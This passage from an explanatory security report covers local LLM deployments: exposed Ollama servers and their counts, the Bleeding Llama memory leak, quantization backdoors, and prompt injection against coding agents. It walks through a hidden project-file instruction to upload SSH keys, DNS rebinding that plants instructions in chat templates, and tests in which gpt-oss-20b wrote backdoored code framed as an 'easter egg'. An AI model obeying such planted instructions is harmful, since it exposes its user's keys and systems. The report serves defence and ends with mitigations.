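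None of this detects a backdoor in the weights. The most practical test is to try the quantized file itself, not just the original. That would quickly expose a model that keeps mentioning McDonald's, but insecure code is harder to spot, and a backdoor with a secret trigger is harder still. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization could disrupt their attack. The right amount varied between models, and too much made the model worse. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights needed about ten times as much noise as Llama 3.1, an amount that already reduced Llama 3.1's quality. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes correcting the changes that quantization causes inside the model when it answers harmless questions, a repair that does not require knowing which attack was used.

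## Exposed Ollama servers and hijacked local agents

A clean model file does not help much if strangers can reach the program running it. They may be able to reach even a local program, depending on settings that have little to do with the model, mainly which connections the server accepts and what an agent has permission to do.

### How a local server becomes public

An inference server waits for requests at a network address and a port, a number that directs traffic to a particular program. An ordinary Ollama installation listens by default on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, as its documentation states, and only programs on the same computer can use that address. Cyera, the security company that published *Bleeding Llama*, writes that Ollama's default is 0.0.0.0, which means every network connection the computer has. That description fits Ollama's Docker image, which listens on every address inside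 its container.

Owners usually open the server themselves. For example, someone who wants to use a desktop's graphics card from a laptop sets the OLLAMA_HOST option to 0.0.0.0. At home, this normally opens the server only to other devices in the house, but on a rented cloud machine with a public address and no firewall, it opens the server to anyone on the internet.

Docker makes the same mistake easier to miss. A Docker command in Ollama's documentation includes "-p 11434:11434", which connects a port on the computer to the same port in the container. Unless the user adds 127.0.0.1 in front, Docker accepts connections on all the computer's addresses, and on Linux it can bypass a simple firewall. The documentation gives the command without a warning. It also shows how to publish the server through ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, which give a program on a home computer a public web address. Neither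 example includes a password.

Ollama's local interface has no login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that anyone who reaches the port can list, use, load, copy or create models. A stranger can also send a model to another server, which matters to a company that has spent months training its own. Old versions are more dangerous because they contain Probllama, a flaw researchers disclosed in 2024 that lets a malicious model registry write files to the server and then take control of it. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* estimates that about 1,000 of the servers it found in February 2026 were still vulnerable.

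### How many servers are exposed

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 300,000, mostly because they measure different things. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (September 2025) relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so it could find only servers that Shodan had already recognised as Ollama. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, published the same month, reported about 18 times as many, using the company's own scan of every port. More than a quarter of the servers it found were not on port 11434. Censys then removed about half of its total as likely honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

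insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, repeated Cisco's search seven months later and found 22 times as many servers. Some of that was growth, but Shodan had also become better at recognising Ollama, and nobody has separated the two effects. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, got a somewhat higher number from Shodan in July.

*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, counts every host seen over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. Home connections often change address, so one computer may be counted many times. A core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity, and that number is close to the one-day counts.

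| Source | Date | Servers | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan results |
| Censys | September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely honeypots | One day |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | 175,108 | All hosts seen in 293 days |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Results of a continuous scan |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Cisco's search, repeated |
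| *Bleeding Llama* | May 2026 | About 300,000 | No method given |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | July 2026 | 32,723 | Shodan results |
| Cornelißen | November 2026 | 7,675 | Rapid7's scan |

A reasonable estimate is that roughly 8,000 to 33,000 servers are exposed on any one day. Cyera's figure is about ten times higher than the other recent counts, but it comes without a method, so there is little reason to prefer it. Many exposed servers also don't respond to prompts. Only 214 of Cisco's 1,139 answered a test question, as did about 1,500 of Censys' 10,600. The rest may still be unsafe, because a stranger can load a model onto an empty server.

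Home routers usually block outside access to Ollama because they reject connections that weren't started from inside the network. LeakIX says the servers it found "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks", but the four hosting companies it names account for only 4,097 servers, a third of the total. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts more broadly, telecom and residential networks made up 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. A substantial minority of exposed servers may well be in homes, where someone has probably configured the router to let traffic through or set up a tunnel.

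A router does not block an attack that arrives through the user's own browser. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw, software for running agents. On Windows, one way of setting it up with Ollama made the Ollama server listen beyond 127.0.0.1. A malicious page could then use DNS rebinding, in which the page's web address first leads to the attacker's site and then switches to the user's own machine, so the browser treats both as the same site. Ollama normally checks which site a request comes from, but DNS rebinding defeats that check when the server listens beyond 127.0.0.1, according to Cross's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (2026). The page could rewrite a model's chat template, leaving hidden instructions in every later conversation.

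### What strangers do with an open server

Scanners find new servers within hours. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports on 14 decoys posing as Ollama and two similar programs. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were probes for information such as model lists and version numbers, and only 6% of the addresses sent requests to generate text.

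Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, repeatedly found the title's question in honeypot logs. Stevens thinks the senders were looking for models they could use for free, not necessarily for computers to break into. There is a market for such access. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* mentions Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which hijacked and sold access to more than 30 models.

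Rapid7's scan in November 2026 gives the best indication of how often strangers alter exposed servers. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 55%, showed signs of outside access. The model lists on 3,091 of them contained odd entries such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address. On 1,817, somebody had loaded a model from a bare IP address, though this could have been the owner. Neither sign shows that anyone stole data, but an owner who finds a "beacon" in the model list should assume that strangers have had full use of the server.

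*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The hijacked server's owner pays for the electricity and may also be blamed for the attacks, since the server's address appears in the targets' logs.

SentinelLABS considers servers with tool-calling the most serious risk, and found tool-calling on 48% of hosts. That percentage probably overstates the danger, because Ollama lists "tools" as a capability when a model can write tool requests, but a separate agent program carries them out. A stranger who can reach only Ollama can get the text of a command but would need another way to run it.

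### Bleeding Llama

The flaw that Cyera named Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory with three requests. A GGUF file lists the dimensions of each block of weights, which multiply to give the number of weights in the block. Vulnerable versions of Ollama used this number without checking it when converting a model from one precision to another. In Cyera's demonstration, the file listed a block of a million 16-bit weights but contained only a fraction of them. Ollama therefore read about 2 megabytes, including whatever came after the weights in memory, and saved it all as a new model.

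Quantization would normally garble the stolen data by rounding it, so the attacker asks for a conversion from 16 to 32 bits, which loses nothing. The attacker also uses the web address of their own server as the new model's name. When the attacker sends the third request, to "push" the model, Ollama uploads it to that address. In the demonstration, the upload contained other users' messages, the standing instructions given to other models, and environment variables, where people often keep access keys. Cyera does not report any theft from a real server.

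The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected. The fix compares the stated number of weights with the actual amount of data before converting anything. *Bleeding Llama* gives a timeline in which Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026 and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. Ollama left Cyera to obtain the public identification number, which did not appear until 1 May. Cyera had warned in February that if Ollama released the fix without calling it a security update, users would not know it was urgent. Anyone who delays ordinary updates but installs security fixes at once relies on developers to label the security fixes.

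### The argument about passwords

Users have been asking for a login since October 2023, when one opened a GitHub issue about protecting Ollama with an access key. LeakIX, which is strongly critical of the maintainers, lists the requests that followed. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a password. One of Ollama's founders rejected it and suggested doing this "with a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being". A proxy is a separate program that receives traffic first and can require a password before passing it on. In January 2025 a collaborator closed another request, saying that Ollama is "an LLM inference engine" and that external projects add other functions.

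The maintainers have a reasonable case. Organisations use many different login systems, established proxies already support them, and a security feature that Ollama wrote itself could have flaws. LeakIX replies that a proxy works but that "nobody does it". *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) seems to support this claim. It reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of all kinds, and only 2% required a login. However, a scan like this can't show how many owners use a proxy, because a well-protected server is hard to recognise from outside.

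LeakIX also compares Ollama to Redis and MongoDB, databases that once accepted outside connections without a password. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. The comparison is a little unfair, as Ollama's ordinary installation accepts only local connections. But the proxy example in Ollama's own documentation has no password, so a user who copied it onto a public server would expose Ollama while apparently following the maintainers' advice. Redis now refuses outside connections until the owner configures them. Ollama could do something similar, or at least print a warning, without supporting every login system.

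### How a web page hijacks an agent

An attacker can hijack a local agent even if the model server listens only on 127.0.0.1 and the machine exposes no ports to the network. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent opens the project's instructions and adds them to the model's context, alongside the user's request. Those instructions contain a hidden instruction to upload the user's SSH keys as part of the fix. The chat template labels which text came from the user and which came from a file, and models are trained to treat the two differently, but nothing forces them to do so. If the model treats the hidden text as a genuine instruction, it writes a command to upload the keys, and the agent program runs it with the user's permissions.

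Local models may be easier to fool than hosted ones. Migdal (2025), in *The security paradox of local LLMs*, describes tests by the software company Quesma on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The first prompt asked for a simple web server with a backdoor, presented as an "easter egg", that would run code sent by a visitor in a particular part of a request. The best version of the prompt worked in 95% of 100 attempts, and other versions in 86% of 800. The second prompt asked a string of silly questions, demanded quick answers, and then asked for a script that would download and run code from Migdal's website. The model complied 43.5% of the time. In a few spot checks, OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 resisted the first prompt but sometimes complied with the second.

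These results are weaker evidence about hijacked agents than the percentages suggest. Quesma gave both prompts to the model directly, as if they came from the user, so a model that complied was doing what its user had apparently asked. The tests show that gpt-oss-20b is bad at recognising a dangerous request, but they did not measure how often it would obey the same words in a web page while working on something else. Quesma also tested only one local model in depth, so the tests can't separate the effects of model size and training.

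The tests of poisoned chat templates suggested that a model's greater ability can help an attacker. A small model is probably worse at noticing a trick, but it is also more likely to fail at what the attacker wants done.

The agent's permissions matter more than the model's size. Suppose a model follows the instructions on one malicious page in 100. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 such pages succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model that follows one in five passes that level after only five pages. The better model takes much longer to hijack, but an agent that reads the web all day will eventually be hijacked anyway. An agent that cannot read the user's keys cannot send them to anyone, whichever model it uses. Migdal warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

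### What happens to prompts inside local software

Privacy can also fail without a hijacked agent or someone connecting over the internet. Ibrahim and colleagues put a unique random code in each prompt, sent the prompts to local programs, and then searched for the codes in memory, files and other users' answers. They found no sign that the programs sent prompts out, which supports the usual reason for running models locally. Over 205 sessions, Ollama made no outside connections, and LM Studio did not transmit prompts.

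The prompts did remain on the machine, though. In the version of LM Studio the researchers tested, a setting called logSensitiveData was on by default, and prompts were still readable in a log file days later. Turning it off and restarting the program stopped this. They found no such copies in Ollama's files. In llama.cpp's server, each prompt left 13 or 14 copies in memory after the answer finished. When 12 users took turns on one server, the researchers recovered text from 11 of them. A patch that erased some of the copies removed 69% of the leftover text, but they could still recover text from the same number of users. They found no leftover text in the server's memory after shutting it down.

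This is a modest risk for someone alone on a home computer, since malware that can search the server's memory can usually read the user's files too. It becomes more serious when a flaw like Bleeding Llama lets outsiders read memory, or when several people share a server. Llama.cpp can require an access key, but this does not stop users with valid keys from learning about each other's conversations. When the server was set to save conversations for later, one user could load another's in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. The server also responds faster to text it has recently processed, so one user could test guesses about how another's prompt began. Gemma, for example, began answering in 0.3 seconds instead of 3 when it had recently processed the text.

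### Defences and their limits

The simplest way to protect an Ollama server is to leave it on 127.0.0.1. In Docker, that means writing "-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434". Owners who need access from elsewhere can use a private network (VPN) or a proxy that requires a password, then check whether the server is exposed by trying to connect from a phone with its Wi-Fi off. Cisco also suggests moving Ollama to an unusual port, but Censys found thousands of servers on such ports, so this only deters scanners that check just the default one.

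Anyone who discovers that their server has been exposed should update it, look for unfamiliar models and replace any keys stored on the machine. According to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default, so the owner may never learn what strangers did. Even a server closed to outside connections accepts requests from any program on the same computer.

The most useful step is to run agents in a container or a separate user account that holds only the files for the current task, with no saved passwords and no internet access beyond what the task needs. Migdal also recommends scanning generated code for dangerous functions before running it, but a plain text search would miss the second Quesma attack, which used arithmetic to spell out the function name "exec". Asking the user to approve each command helps too, but stops helping once the user gets tired of reading them. A coding agent still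 has to read and change its project, so a hijacked one can damage the project or add a backdoor that later runs outside the container.
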